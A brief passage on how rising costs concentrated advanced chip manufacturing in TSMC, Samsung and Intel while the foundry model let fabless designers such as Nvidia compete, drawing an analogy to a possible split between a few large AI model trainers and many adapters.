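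The cost of staying at the frontier rose faster than most chipmakers' profits. More than twenty companies manufactured the most advanced logic chips in the early 2000s, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel do now. But more companies could compete in chip design once TSMC offered to manufacture for anyone, because companies such as Nvidia no longer needed to own a factory. AI could divide in a similar way, with a few companies training the largest models and many others adapting them.
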